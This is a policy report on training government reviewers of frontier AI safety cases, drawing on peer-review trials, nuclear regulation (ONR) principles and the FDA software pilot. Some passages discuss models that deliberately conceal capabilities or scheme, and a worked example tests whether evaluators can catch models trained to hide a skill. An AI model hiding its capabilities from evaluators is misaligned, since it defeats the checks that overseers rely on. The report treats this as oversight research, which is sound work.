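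The study shows that two competent people can read the same short argument and list very different flaws. It cannot show what fraction of the flaws they found, because nobody knew how many there were. There were also only two readers, both members of the research team.

Greenwell and colleagues used the results, along with five existing catalogues of fallacies, to compile a list of 33 fallacies in eight categories for engineers with no training in logic. One is arguing from ignorance, where a safety case treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety without describing a thorough search. Another is oversimplification, where a safety case relies on a model of the system without showing that the model matches the real system.

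They left out deliberate deception because they assumed safety arguments don't contain it, and wishful thinking because they thought it very unlikely to appear explicitly. Both played a part in the Nimrod case, though neither would have been visible as a step in the argument. A trainee who learns the list will still need to learn when to distrust the facts and the people supplying them.

Greenwell and colleagues planned to test the list in controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would mark arguments as sound or fallacious. They do not appear to have published results. The best experimental evidence on training reviewers therefore comes from medicine.

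### Planted errors in medical papers

Researchers randomly assigned 607 peer reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, to a training workshop, a self-study package or no training. Over the study, all of them received the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors that the researchers had inserted. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. These experienced reviewers therefore missed about two thirds of the major errors in each paper.

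An earlier report on the same trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), reports the groups' results separately. On the first paper after training, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, about one more than the untrained group's 2.13. In a test six months after the training, the benefit was no longer apparent.

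Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the paper. In the two trained groups, 92% and 84% did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Rejection was correct, because every paper in the trial contained serious errors. But the training may just have made reviewers harsher, and the trial couldn't test for this because it included no sound papers. A government that tests its reviewers should include some sound arguments and count how many the reviewers wrongly reject.

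Three quarters of the untrained group reached the right verdict after finding only about two of the nine major errors. That would be enough for a journal to reject the paper, but much less satisfactory for a safety case, which a reviewer usually sends back for revision. The developer could fix both of the flaws on the reviewer's list and return a document that still contained the other seven.

Reviewers caught some types of error much more often than others. They most often detected biased randomisation, a flaw in how researchers assign patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper reported this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers were particularly bad at spotting errors about a study's context. This is discouraging for safety cases, where the main question is often whether a test resembles real use.

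Other research on peer review gives little reason to expect more from short courses. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) covers ten randomised trials and finds that training may lead to little or no improvement. Its estimate that reviewers find 3.25 of nine errors with training and 2.7 without comes from one study of 418 reviewers. That study is probably the BMJ trial, so the estimate should not count as separate confirmation. *Keep calm and carry on*, a paper on the failings of peer review, gives 418 as the size of that trial's smallest round. In two further trials, emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely papers reported their methods.

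The economist Kevin Boudreau, who reviewed the evidence on peer review more broadly, rejects the view that it is highly ineffective and describes it as working under tight constraints. Some of those constraints need not apply to government. BMJ reviewers worked alone and could not question the researchers, whereas a government review team can spend weeks on a document, divide up the work and interview the people who wrote it. But medical papers follow a familiar format, and their reviewers know the usual mistakes. Reviewers of frontier AI have less experience to draw on, and reading the document will not reveal some of the errors they are looking for.

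The trials tested only brief training, and Schroter and colleagues called for research on longer courses. Without that research, a government should not assume that a two-day workshop has produced competent reviewers. It should also retest reviewers after six months, because a test at the end of the course would have made the BMJ's training look more useful than it was.

### Leveson's objection to safety cases

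Some critics, most prominently the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, blame the format itself. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises two of her objections. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and ignore the rest. They also often make their argument after the design is complete, when it is too late to make the system safer. Leveson told a workshop in 2020 that anyone using hazard analysis to prove a system safe was using it wrong and that the goal was "futile", according to Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020). She wants engineers to use hazard analysis during design to work out what safety requires.

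The bias may spread from writers to reviewers. On an email list for safety engineers in 2014, one participant described Leveson's view that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. A reader who follows a developer's argument claim by claim considers the developer's questions in the developer's order, and it takes extra effort to think of questions the argument leaves out.

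One reply is that confirmation bias exists everywhere. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin (2014), a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs, and who often work for the manufacturer, did not suffer from it "in spades" if it was such a problem. His example is weaker now, because investigations after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 criticised how much of the approval work regulators had left to Boeing. Another participant, who had worked on a three-year rail project, agreed that the bias was a natural human failing but thought it affected all forms of regulation. On that project, the safety case had helped a changing team of 50 people make sure they had dealt with every hazard.

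Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins answer the critics in more detail. They reject some objections for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also point out that one could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth the cost, so safety cases are not unusual in lacking a good answer.

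Leveson's 2011 paper also claimed that some industries that use safety cases have had much higher accident rates, and gave offshore oil as an example. Peter Wilkinson's review calls this a "bold statement". A higher accident rate does not show that safety cases cause accidents, because offshore oil was already dangerous when Britain began requiring them, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A useful study would compare similar installations under different rules, or accident rates before and after the change.

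Controlled evidence is also weak. One contributor to the email discussion dismissed an experiment others had raised, because nobody in it had acted as a sceptical critic. They called the evidence offered so far "so weak as to be useless" and supported calls for serious study. To settle the matter, an experiment would need to give the same flawed systems to two groups of reviewers, one working from safety cases and the other from fixed requirements, and count how many unsafe systems each group approved.

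The Nimrod accident supports Leveson's account of how people write safety cases, and Haddon-Cave lists the same fault among the general shortcomings of safety cases. The accident is weaker evidence about how people review them, because QinetiQ's staff had not read the argument, so its one-sidedness could not have misled them. A fixed rule requiring fire suppression in that part of the aircraft might have saved the crew, if someone had inspected the aircraft for it. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended keeping them but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety, and giving the people who operate and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them.

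### Independent readings and adversarial instructions

The simplest countermeasure is to have several people read the safety case and write down their doubts before discussing it, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did. Greenwell and colleagues' results support this. In one argument, the first reader found 15 fallacies and the second found 14 more. If each reader independently finds 30% of the flaws, roughly the BMJ rate, five readers together will find 83%.

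In practice they will find fewer, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and any one reader has a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. The average is still 30%, but five readers would find 97% of the easy flaws and only 41% of the hard ones, or 69% overall. Adding a sixth reader with the same training would help less than adding someone who finds different things hard, such as a former safety engineer on a team of machine-learning researchers.

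A team leader can also tell reviewers to try to prove the system unsafe and write up the result as a counter-case. Experts strongly favour this. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* recommends considering why a system may be unsafe, and Haddon-Cave criticises safety cases that leave this out. But nobody in these debates cites a trial showing that the instruction helps reviewers find more flaws. It could also lead them to report more flaws that don't exist, and they could search indefinitely for ways the system might be dangerous. A team could set a time limit and report which routes to harm it explored, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was if it found nothing.

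Eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, builds the search for doubts into the safety case. The writer lists reasons why each claim might be false, why its evidence might be unreliable and why the inference might fail, and gains confidence only by eliminating them. A writer who has eliminated eight out of ten doubts reports the confidence as 8|10, which is a count and not an 80% probability. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 takes a similar approach to doubts.

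If BAE had reported the Nimrod hazards in this form, it would have had to write something like 60|100 on the first page, which would have been hard to overlook. However, the count includes only the doubts that somebody thought of, and a writer can improve it by listing trivial, easily eliminated ones. The method makes unfinished work more visible, but reviewers still have to look for missing doubts themselves. The case for the method rests more on this reasoning than on any measured improvement in what reviewers find.

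### Language models as a second reader

Computers might help find some of the doubts that reviewers miss. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues worked on this before large language models existed, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016), because manual review requires expensive experts. A current model can read a long safety case in minutes and suggest as many defeaters as anyone asks for, so the hard part is now deciding which of them matter.

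One reason to keep people in charge of that decision is that the panel of model copies Barrett, Fox and colleagues consulted rated seven very different doubts almost equally likely. Newer models may do better, but a team should check this on arguments whose flaws it already knows. It should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who works through 200 weak objections may be tired on reaching a serious one.

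The greater danger is that reviewers relax when a model helps them. Suppose a safety case contains 20 flaws, of which a reviewer working alone would find 12 and a model would find ten. If the reviewer works just as hard with the model's help and the two find flaws independently, the reviewer will find six of the ten that the model missed, for a total of 16. If the reviewer skims and finds only one of those ten, the total falls to 11, fewer than the reviewer would have found alone. The team would probably not notice, because the list of flaws would look thorough.

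Reviewers can reduce this risk by submitting their own lists before they see the model's, which also lets the team measure what the model adds. But the developer can run the same model on a draft and fix everything it flags. If the government's reviewers then get a clean result from the model, it shows only that the developer has already used the tool. Reviewers should therefore vary the models and instructions they use, without telling developers in advance which ones.

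### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap estimate that could compare two reviews of a risk report also works for two reviewers on the same team. If the first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common, the second caught half of the first reviewer's flaws, so those 10 are probably about half of all the flaws. That makes about 20 in total. The two reviewers found 16 between them, so about 4 remain unseen.

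For Greenwell and colleagues' third safety argument, the two readers listed ten and eight flaws, with four in common. The same method gives an estimated total of 20, which means the readers missed about six. The estimate is rough, since three flaws in common would have given about 27 and five would have given 16. The first argument shows how the method can fail. Its lists of 15 and 18 flaws, with four in common, imply a total of about 68, but much of that comes from one reader getting bored with marking the same mistake. Somebody should therefore decide what counts as a single flaw before calculating the total.

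Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, which is the more dangerous error. Imagine a safety case with 12 easy flaws, each of which any reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Two reviewers would typically find about 12 flaws each, with about eight in common. The formula would give a total of about 17, implying that they had missed only one or two. The actual total is 32, and they have missed about 17. High agreement between two reviewers with similar backgrounds is therefore poor evidence that they have found nearly everything. The estimate will be too high if one reviewer concentrates on the test results and the other on the logic, because their lists will overlap very little.

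Planting flaws gives a more direct measure of what reviewers miss. For example, an instructor might insert ten flaws into a real safety case, and a reviewer might find six of them along with 12 that were already there. If the reviewer is equally good at finding both kinds, the 12 are about 60% of the original flaws, so there were about 20 and the reviewer missed about eight.

Ten planted flaws are too few for a precise estimate, since finding six of them is consistent with a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%, which puts the number of real flaws between 14 and 46. The planted flaws must also resemble the real ones. METR made this point about Anthropic's auditing exercises, in which the planted problems were too easy to find. In the BMJ trial, an instructor who had planted only biased randomisation would have concluded that reviewers were much better at finding flaws than they were.

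The Nimrod case and the fallacy study suggest a good mixture of errors for trainees to find: a safeguard that does not exist, a failure rate that contradicts the company's own records, evidence that is irrelevant to its claim, and two components that work separately but not together. Trainees would need some records and a few people to interview, since they could not detect the first two errors by reading the safety argument alone. The instructor should score each type separately, because an average would hide which types a trainee misses. For example, a trainee who finds every logical error but no false statements needs to practise asking questions.

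Testing whether a course works takes more people than most review teams have. Individual scores in the BMJ trial varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on the first paper, so a trial would need about 57 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one error out of nine. Detecting an improvement as small as the one Cochrane reports would take nearly 190 in each. Britain, the United States and the EU could pool their trainees and use the same test documents, or recruit graduate students as additional participants. Testing the same people before and after the course would require fewer participants, but they would need different documents each time, in a random order, because one safety case may be easier to criticise than another.

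## Writing assessment principles for reviewers

Two competent reviewers can list very different flaws in the same safety argument, as Greenwell and colleagues' readers did. This becomes a problem when reviewers also disagree about what a good safety case should contain, because the developer's result then depends on who reads it. Regulators in some older industries reduce this problem by publishing assessment principles, which are statements of what their reviewers expect a good safety case to show.

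Britain's nuclear regulators have published assessment principles for their reviewers since 1979. The current edition is *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. It has 225 pages, including minor revisions made in 2020. A draft of the next edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), is about half as long. ONR expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

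### How ONR words a principle

Each principle has a code, a title and usually one sentence, followed by guidance. Under Principle ERL.1, a claim that equipment is reliable should reflect how new the equipment is, how much relevant experience people have with it, and how uncertain the data and design methods are. If there are no reliability data, the guidance is to examine the scientific issues fully, look at comparable past cases and carry out regular reviews as knowledge improves. Complex equipment may also need an independent assessment.

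ERL.1 applies equally to a valve and a computer. It specifies no test or failure rate, so the inspector has to judge whether the operator's evidence is good enough. Principle SC.5 is just as general. It says a safety case should identify "areas of optimism and uncertainty, together with their significance", and an AI regulator could use it unchanged.

The guidance sometimes includes a number. Operators often install several devices to do the same job, but one cause may disable all of them. ONR therefore advises inspectors not to accept claims better than one failure in 100,000 demands for such a group, and perhaps only one in 1,000 if the system is complex or new. If an AI developer has three filters that each miss 1% of dangerous requests, multiplying the rates gives one miss in a million. A reviewer following ONR's guidance would accept one in 100,000 at best, and probably only a much weaker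 claim. The developer could still argue for a better figure, but it would need unusually strong data.

In June 2026 ONR also issued a new guide for its inspectors, ONR's *Safety cases*. It lists nine qualities of a good safety case, such as accuracy and balance, and gives typical symptoms of trouble for each. Several of the symptoms would be familiar to anyone who has read AI safety arguments:

- The writers use expert judgement to support a claim without enough rigour or challenge, much as DeepMind's diagram cited "expert consensus".
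- They put off problems they could easily fix to an action plan with uncertain dates.
- They justify decisions after making them.
- They assume the system is safe and play down anything difficult or uncertain.

New reviewers will probably find symptoms easier to use than principles, because symptoms describe what a bad document looks like. But a document can have none of the symptoms and still be wrong.

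### What operators must do and what inspectors expect

The principles help inspectors judge whether operators have met their legal duties. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every site licence, including one that requires an adequate safety case. Operators must also reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

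Because most of the principles are not law, ONR writes them with "should". It reserves "must" for a few fundamental principles that reflect legal duties, such as the one that whoever runs a facility has the main responsibility for its safety. Inspectors choose which principles apply to each case and put the overall balance of safety ahead of satisfying every principle. An operator can take a different approach if it shows that the result is equally safe, although inspectors may then look more closely. ONR takes the same view of established industry practice. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports on a new ONR policy emphasising that the law does not prescribe such practice.

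Reviewers of frontier AI in Britain and the United States have no comparable legal test. A nuclear inspector who says that an operator should do more can point to the duty to reduce risk, but an AI reviewer who says the same is only expressing an opinion. Until such a duty exists, reviewers could judge each argument against the developer's own claim. If a company says the risk is "very low", they would check whether its evidence shows that. They should then ask the decision-maker whether "very low" is low enough.

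### Sampling a safety case

ONR does not check every part of every safety case. Inspectors decide how much to examine based on their confidence in the operator's management and its process for writing safety cases, the hazards involved, and recent events at that facility or similar ones. They may also visit the site to see whether the safety case describes it accurately.

Even a small sample can expose careless work. BAE left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards open, so a reviewer who checked five at random would have had a 92% chance of finding an open one. A single serious mistake is much harder to find this way. If a safety case makes 60 claims and a reviewer checks 12 at random, the chance of finding at least one of six bad claims is about 75%, but the chance of finding a lone bad claim is only 20%. Reviewers should therefore check every claim that would defeat the whole argument if false, and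 sample the rest at random to learn how careful the writers were.

Two of ONR's four considerations depend on knowing the operator well. AI developers have written few safety cases, so reviewers have little basis for confidence in them and should start with large samples. Reviewers should also treat each mistake they find as evidence about the claims they did not check. When METR found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey of 16 people, it had reason to check the company's other summaries more closely.

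### Numbers that direct attention

ONR uses two levels of risk to decide where inspectors should spend their time. For members of the public, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable. Below one in a million, inspectors need not press for improvements and need only check that the argument is valid. Between the two levels, they ask whether the operator could reasonably do more.

Inspectors treat these figures as rough guides. ONR warns them not to get drawn into arguments about refining a calculation to bring it just under a target, because a small change in an estimate "does not make an unsafe situation safe". When an estimate only just meets the target, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of it.

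The draft edition also sets two levels for accidents that kill 100 or more people: an upper level of one in 100,000 per year and a lower level of one in ten million per year. In Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical AI safety case, the risk of killing 1,000 people became unacceptable at one in ten million per year. Their developer would therefore have to stop at about the same frequency at which a nuclear inspector would no longer be concerned, although the AI threshold is for 1,000 deaths and the nuclear one starts at 100.

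ONR (2026) explains in its consultation document why the new edition will call the figures "risk indicators" instead of "numerical targets". The lower level becomes a "regulatory focus level", to make clear that inspectors use it to decide where to look and that it is not a goal for operators. ONR is also changing some values. For radiation doses to people outside a site in normal operation, it proposes to raise the lower level from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, so inspectors would examine fewer small doses.

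Inspectors can stop at the lower level only if the estimate of risk is credible. Nobody can yet make a credible estimate of the yearly chance that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe, so AI reviewers should not copy ONR's figures. They could still use other numbers to decide how closely to examine a safety case. For example, they could examine a hacking safety case in full if the model is within two doublings of the red line, and check only a sample of it if the gap is larger.

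### The inspectors

The principles are for specialists. Under the Energy Act 2013, ONR appoints its inspectors in writing and specifies which legal powers each may use. In the June guide, ONR reminds them to stay within those powers and their own professional knowledge. If a submission combines nuclear safety with security or environmental protection, they should consult colleagues or other regulators. An AI review team would need the same rule, since someone who can judge a hacking test may know nothing about biological viruses.

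The guide also serves as training material. An appendix lists the faults that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case, along with seven traps that Tim Kelly described. One trap is "the illusion of pictures", in which an elaborate diagram makes people overconfident in the argument it shows. ONR tells inspectors to read the relevant chapters of *The Nimrod Review* instead of relying on the summary. It also tells them not to insist on any particular notation, and to ask whether logical argument and evidence show that the facility is safe.

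Reading about old failures probably helps, but the BMJ trial is a reason to doubt that reading alone makes someone good at finding flaws. A principle such as ERL.1 is useful to an engineer who already knows what reliability data look like. If a government published similar principles for AI before hiring people with that kind of knowledge, its reviewers would know which questions to ask but could not judge the answers.

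### The nearest equivalents for frontier AI

Several organisations have written guidance for judging AI developers, but most of it covers company policies or tests. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposes seven criteria, with 21 more specific indicators, for grading the policies in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Graders give a framework one of six grades on each criterion, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grade depends on how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes.

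Credibility is the criterion closest to judging an argument. Graders ask whether the company's measures would logically lead to an acceptable level of risk, whether empirical evidence supports this, and whether experts find it believable. Suppose a company promises to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. This reduces risk only if the tests detect the crossing in time, managers obey the policy, and the pause lasts until the company has better safeguards. A grader can question each of these conditions. However, a company with an A for its policy may still write a poor safety case for a particular model.

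Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric. In a survey, outside researchers assign grades independently. In a Delphi study, they also discuss their reasons at a workshop and can then change their grades. In an audit, a third party sees confidential documents and interviews staff. A government could start with a survey, which needs no cooperation from the company. If it later holds a workshop, it could keep a record of the original grades, because agreement reached only after hearing a persuasive colleague is weaker evidence that the grade is right.

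"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" acknowledges that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart, and that it weights all criteria equally. It also encourages regulators to start practising now, because judging these frameworks may later become part of their job.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, went further and scored 12 companies' frameworks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The table compares this "peer ceiling" with the median in each of the four areas.

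| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying each other, but copying would do much less for their risk analysis. Either the industry has not yet worked out how to analyze risk well, or criteria from older industries are a poor fit for AI. This limit on risk analysis matters most for safety cases, because risk analysis covers how much risk a company will accept and which measurements would show that it has exceeded that level.

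Stelling and colleagues assessed whether companies had made certain commitments, not how good those commitments were, so the scores are a poor guide to safety. They also date from 2025, and at least one company, Google, has since revised its framework. Reviewers could still copy how the researchers documented each of their 780 scores, with a quotation from the framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. These records let anyone who disagrees with a score see exactly where they disagree.

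The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include institutes from Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, met in Seoul in July 2026 as it completed its first best-practice document on testing. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises outside evaluators on setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping logs. A reviewer could turn most of this advice into questions, such as whether the evaluators kept logs and what they show about failed attempts. But an evaluator could follow all of the advice and still measure, very well, something with little bearing on the developer's claim.

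In an essay about limited resources, written for the network, France's AI institute recommends that evaluators first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it. If no possible result would change the decision, the test is not worth running.

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case followed CAE guidance, which covers arguments. But safety engineers wrote that guidance for systems in general, so reviewers have to decide for themselves which evidence about an AI model is strong. Nobody appears to have published principles like ONR's for what a good argument about a frontier model should contain.

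### Whether to borrow the nuclear standard

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* advocates staying close to established safety engineering. AI researchers cite the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to justify using them for AI. The paper argues that this record supports AI safety cases only if the researchers also adopt the methods behind it, and that so far they have mostly used the name without the methods.

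Its main criticism is that AI developers start on the safety argument too late. They tend to finish a model, test it and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A developer worried about biological weapons could likewise remove dangerous material from the training data and explain in the safety case what it removed and why. Tests on the finished model would then be additional evidence. ONR similarly expects operators not to use a safety case to justify decisions they have already made.

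The paper also objects to part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The template links evidence directly to the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough. The criticism is fair because a promise to watch for new kinds of attack does not show that there will be none.

In another early paper on AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases. That is a reason for caution, but this objection is weaker because the ministry was considering them as a replacement for safety cases. The outside team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case wrote counter-cases to go alongside it, and at least one raised a problem that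 DeepMind could test.

The first argument for lighter expectations in AI is that the field lacks established practice. ONR's inspectors first ask whether an operator has followed good practice, which the nuclear industry built up over decades of running reactors. AI developers have no comparable practice for showing, for example, that a model is not hiding its abilities. If reviewers required nuclear levels of assurance, every developer would fail, and a decision-maker could not use the results to tell a careful company from a careless one.

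Guidance for AI also has to be short enough to rewrite several times a year. ONR last rewrote its principles in 2014, does not plan to review its June guide until 2031, and expects operators to carry out a full safety review about every ten years. DeepMind, by contrast, expected its argument about scheming to last about four months. Some AI researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports Ryan Greenblatt's view that they are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

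Unfamiliar technology is a poor reason to ask for less evidence. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries learned gradually from accidents, but some AI accidents could be irreversible, and a model might deliberately conceal what it can do. ONR also expects more rigour when a hazard is large or poorly understood. A lighter standard is therefore reasonable for weak models, but not for the models that worry people most.

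A government could keep most of the benefits of both approaches by adopting the form of the nuclear principles but writing new, much shorter content. It should keep the expectation that a safety case begins during development. If no developer can meet a principle, reviewers could do what ONR does with old facilities that fall short of modern standards. ONR asks whether the operator could reasonably do more now and looks for a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Reviewers could record how far a developer falls short and compare its plan with those of other developers.

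### A draft principle on missing capabilities

Inability arguments are a good place to start because reviewers have already found many ways they can go wrong. ONR also has a rule for a similar problem. An operator that cannot show that a radiological hazard is absent should assume one of an appropriate size and justify that assumption. A principle for frontier AI in the same form might read as follows.

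> **AC.1 Evidence that a capability is absent.** A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability should rest on evidence that would probably have revealed the capability if the model had it.

The guidance below it could be brief:

- The safety case should define the capability, the version of the model, the tools it can use and the date on which the claim expires.
- Evaluators should show that their methods can find a similar capability in a model that is known to have it.
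- Some of the evidence should come from the model's development, such as records of what the developer removed from the training data.
- If the developer cannot show that the capability is absent, reviewers should assume that it is present and assess the safeguards on that basis.
- A developer may use other evidence if it gives equal confidence.

Suppose, for example, that a developer claims its new model cannot give a novice meaningful help with making a biological weapon. The model correctly answered 36 of 120 multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses (30%), while virologists averaged 55%. Three experts looked at the scores and agreed with the claim. The developer intends to rely on this result for as long as it sells the model.

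This submission would do well on a simple checklist because it has a defined danger, a test, a human baseline and expert opinion. AC.1 requires the reviewer to ask how a capable model would have scored, so the reviewer requests the model's answers. The model refused 48 of the questions, and the evaluators marked every refusal as wrong. It got half of the 72 questions it answered right, which is close to the virologists' average. The refused questions may have been harder, so the model might not do as well on the full test. But a knowledgeable model that often refuses could also have scored 30%, so the result is very weak evidence of ignorance.

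The submission also falls short of the guidance. It has no expiry date and no evidence from development, and the evaluators never showed that their test could detect a capable model. The test is narrower than the claim, because a model that does badly on multiple-choice questions might still help someone solve practical problems over several weeks. The reviewer should reject the argument without concluding that the model is dangerous. Until the developer repeats the test on a version that does not refuse, the reviewer should assume the model has the knowledge and ask how well the safeguards would stop a determined user.

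Suppose the developer returns with better evidence. It trained 20 copies of the model to hide a harmless skill of similar difficulty, and its evaluators caught 18 of them. They then used the same methods on the virus questions and found little knowledge. If they would miss 10% of capable models and wrongly flag 5% of incapable ones, this result would raise a reviewer's confidence that the model lacks the capability from 70% to about 96%. But 20 copies is a small sample, and the true miss rate could be as high as 32%, which would lower that confidence to about 87%. The reviewer also has to judge whether a harmless skill is as easy to find as a dangerous one. AC.1 directs the developer and the reviewer to these questions, though it does not settle them.

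A government could test an assessment principle by giving two groups of reviewers the same submissions, some of them sound, and giving the principle to only one group. It could then compare the flaws and false alarms each group reports. This would be better than testing the principle on an example written to fail, because such an example is an easy test.

### Developers who write to the guidance

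Once reviewers publish what they expect, developers will write documents that appear to meet it. Haddon-Cave found that some safety cases existed only for compliance, and that some had even been prepared by consultants' secretaries. A company could quickly raise a low score from SaferAI in the same way, by adding a missing commitment to its framework. But California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

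Non-binding language has not protected the nuclear industry from excessive paperwork. Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) carries ONR's account of a government taskforce, which found that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity and that the system had more process than the risks justified. The principles may not have been to blame, since licence conditions, lawyers and cautious managers can also lengthen a document. In response to the finding, ONR began what it calls a safety case reset. Its deputy director Colin Tait says the aim is to restore safety cases to their original purpose as a practical tool for managing risk (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

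The draft principles state that the main user of a safety case is the operator. Reviewers of AI could check whether a developer uses its safety case by asking one of its engineers when they last used it to make a decision. If nobody outside the policy team has opened the safety case, the developer probably wrote it for the regulator.

Language models make the problem worse, because developers can now use them to write a fluent paragraph for every principle on a list. ONR expects operators to disclose where they have used AI to write or analyse a safety case, and to check that the results are suitable. ONR itself used AI, with human oversight, to help draft its new principles. Disclosure is worth copying, but people can also write polished paragraphs that lack substance.

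Keeping the guidance secret would make it harder to exploit, but honest developers would then have to guess what reviewers wanted. Reviewers could instead publish the principles and keep secret which claims they will sample. They should also write down their own doubts about a safety case before comparing it with the principles, and record any serious flaws they find that the guidance doesn't cover. If they find no such flaws for several reviews in a row, they have probably stopped looking beyond the guidance, though the safety cases may instead have become very good.

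The best protection is to ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the safety work. If a principle requires "a robust approach to elicitation", a developer can satisfy it by writing those words. To satisfy AC.1, the developer has to show that its evaluators can find a hidden skill. A company that trains 20 models to show this will learn whether its tests work, even if it only wants to please a regulator.

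## Voluntary pilots, from FDA precertification to regulatory sandboxes

Reviewers need real submissions to practise on, and until a law requires companies to send them, officials have to ask for volunteers. Regulators of medical devices and financial services have run voluntary pilots for years. One of the best documented is the software precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran from 2017 to 2022. The FDA, which decides whether medical devices can be sold in the United States, wanted to know whether it could appraise a software company once and then review each of the company's products more briefly. It ended the pilot after concluding that the method was impractical under existing law.

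### Appraising the company before its products

Congress designed the American system for reviewing medical devices in 1976. It suits a hospital bed better than a phone app that detects irregular heartbeats, whose maker may want to release improvements every month. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA explains that companies submit some material about how they work in general, so reviewers read the same material for every product. Under the precertification plan, officials would start with an "Excellence Appraisal" of how a company develops, tests and maintains its software. A company that did well would get a shorter "Streamlined Review" of each product and would share data on how its products performed after release.

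Much of a frontier developer's safety case also stays the same from one model to the next, such as who can stop a release and how the company protects its models from theft. Reviewers could examine these once and use the time they save to study the new model. But the FDA assumed that consistent, rigorous development produces safe software, which holds less well for frontier models because even careful developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it.

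More than 100 companies applied to join the pilot, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or companies identical questions. An agency that wanted to question every American frontier developer might need the same approval even if there were only six, because the regulations presume that a request to most of an industry involves at least ten.

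### What happened at a practice appraisal

The early appraisals took three or four days, either at the company's offices or at the FDA's headquarters. In its 2019 mid-year update, the FDA said that each of its teams included at least one expert in software, clinical practice, product review, compliance and business operations. The officials met the people who worked on a product, looked at the tools and records those people used, and asked how measurements affected their decisions. They did not run a traditional audit of whether staff had followed company procedures.

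At first the FDA mostly asked companies to explain what they did. By the time of *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), it was asking for figures showing that their processes worked and collecting most of this evidence before the meeting. Appraisals also moved online because of the pandemic. The FDA later judged that remote appraisals were useful but that in-person visits had gone into considerably more depth.

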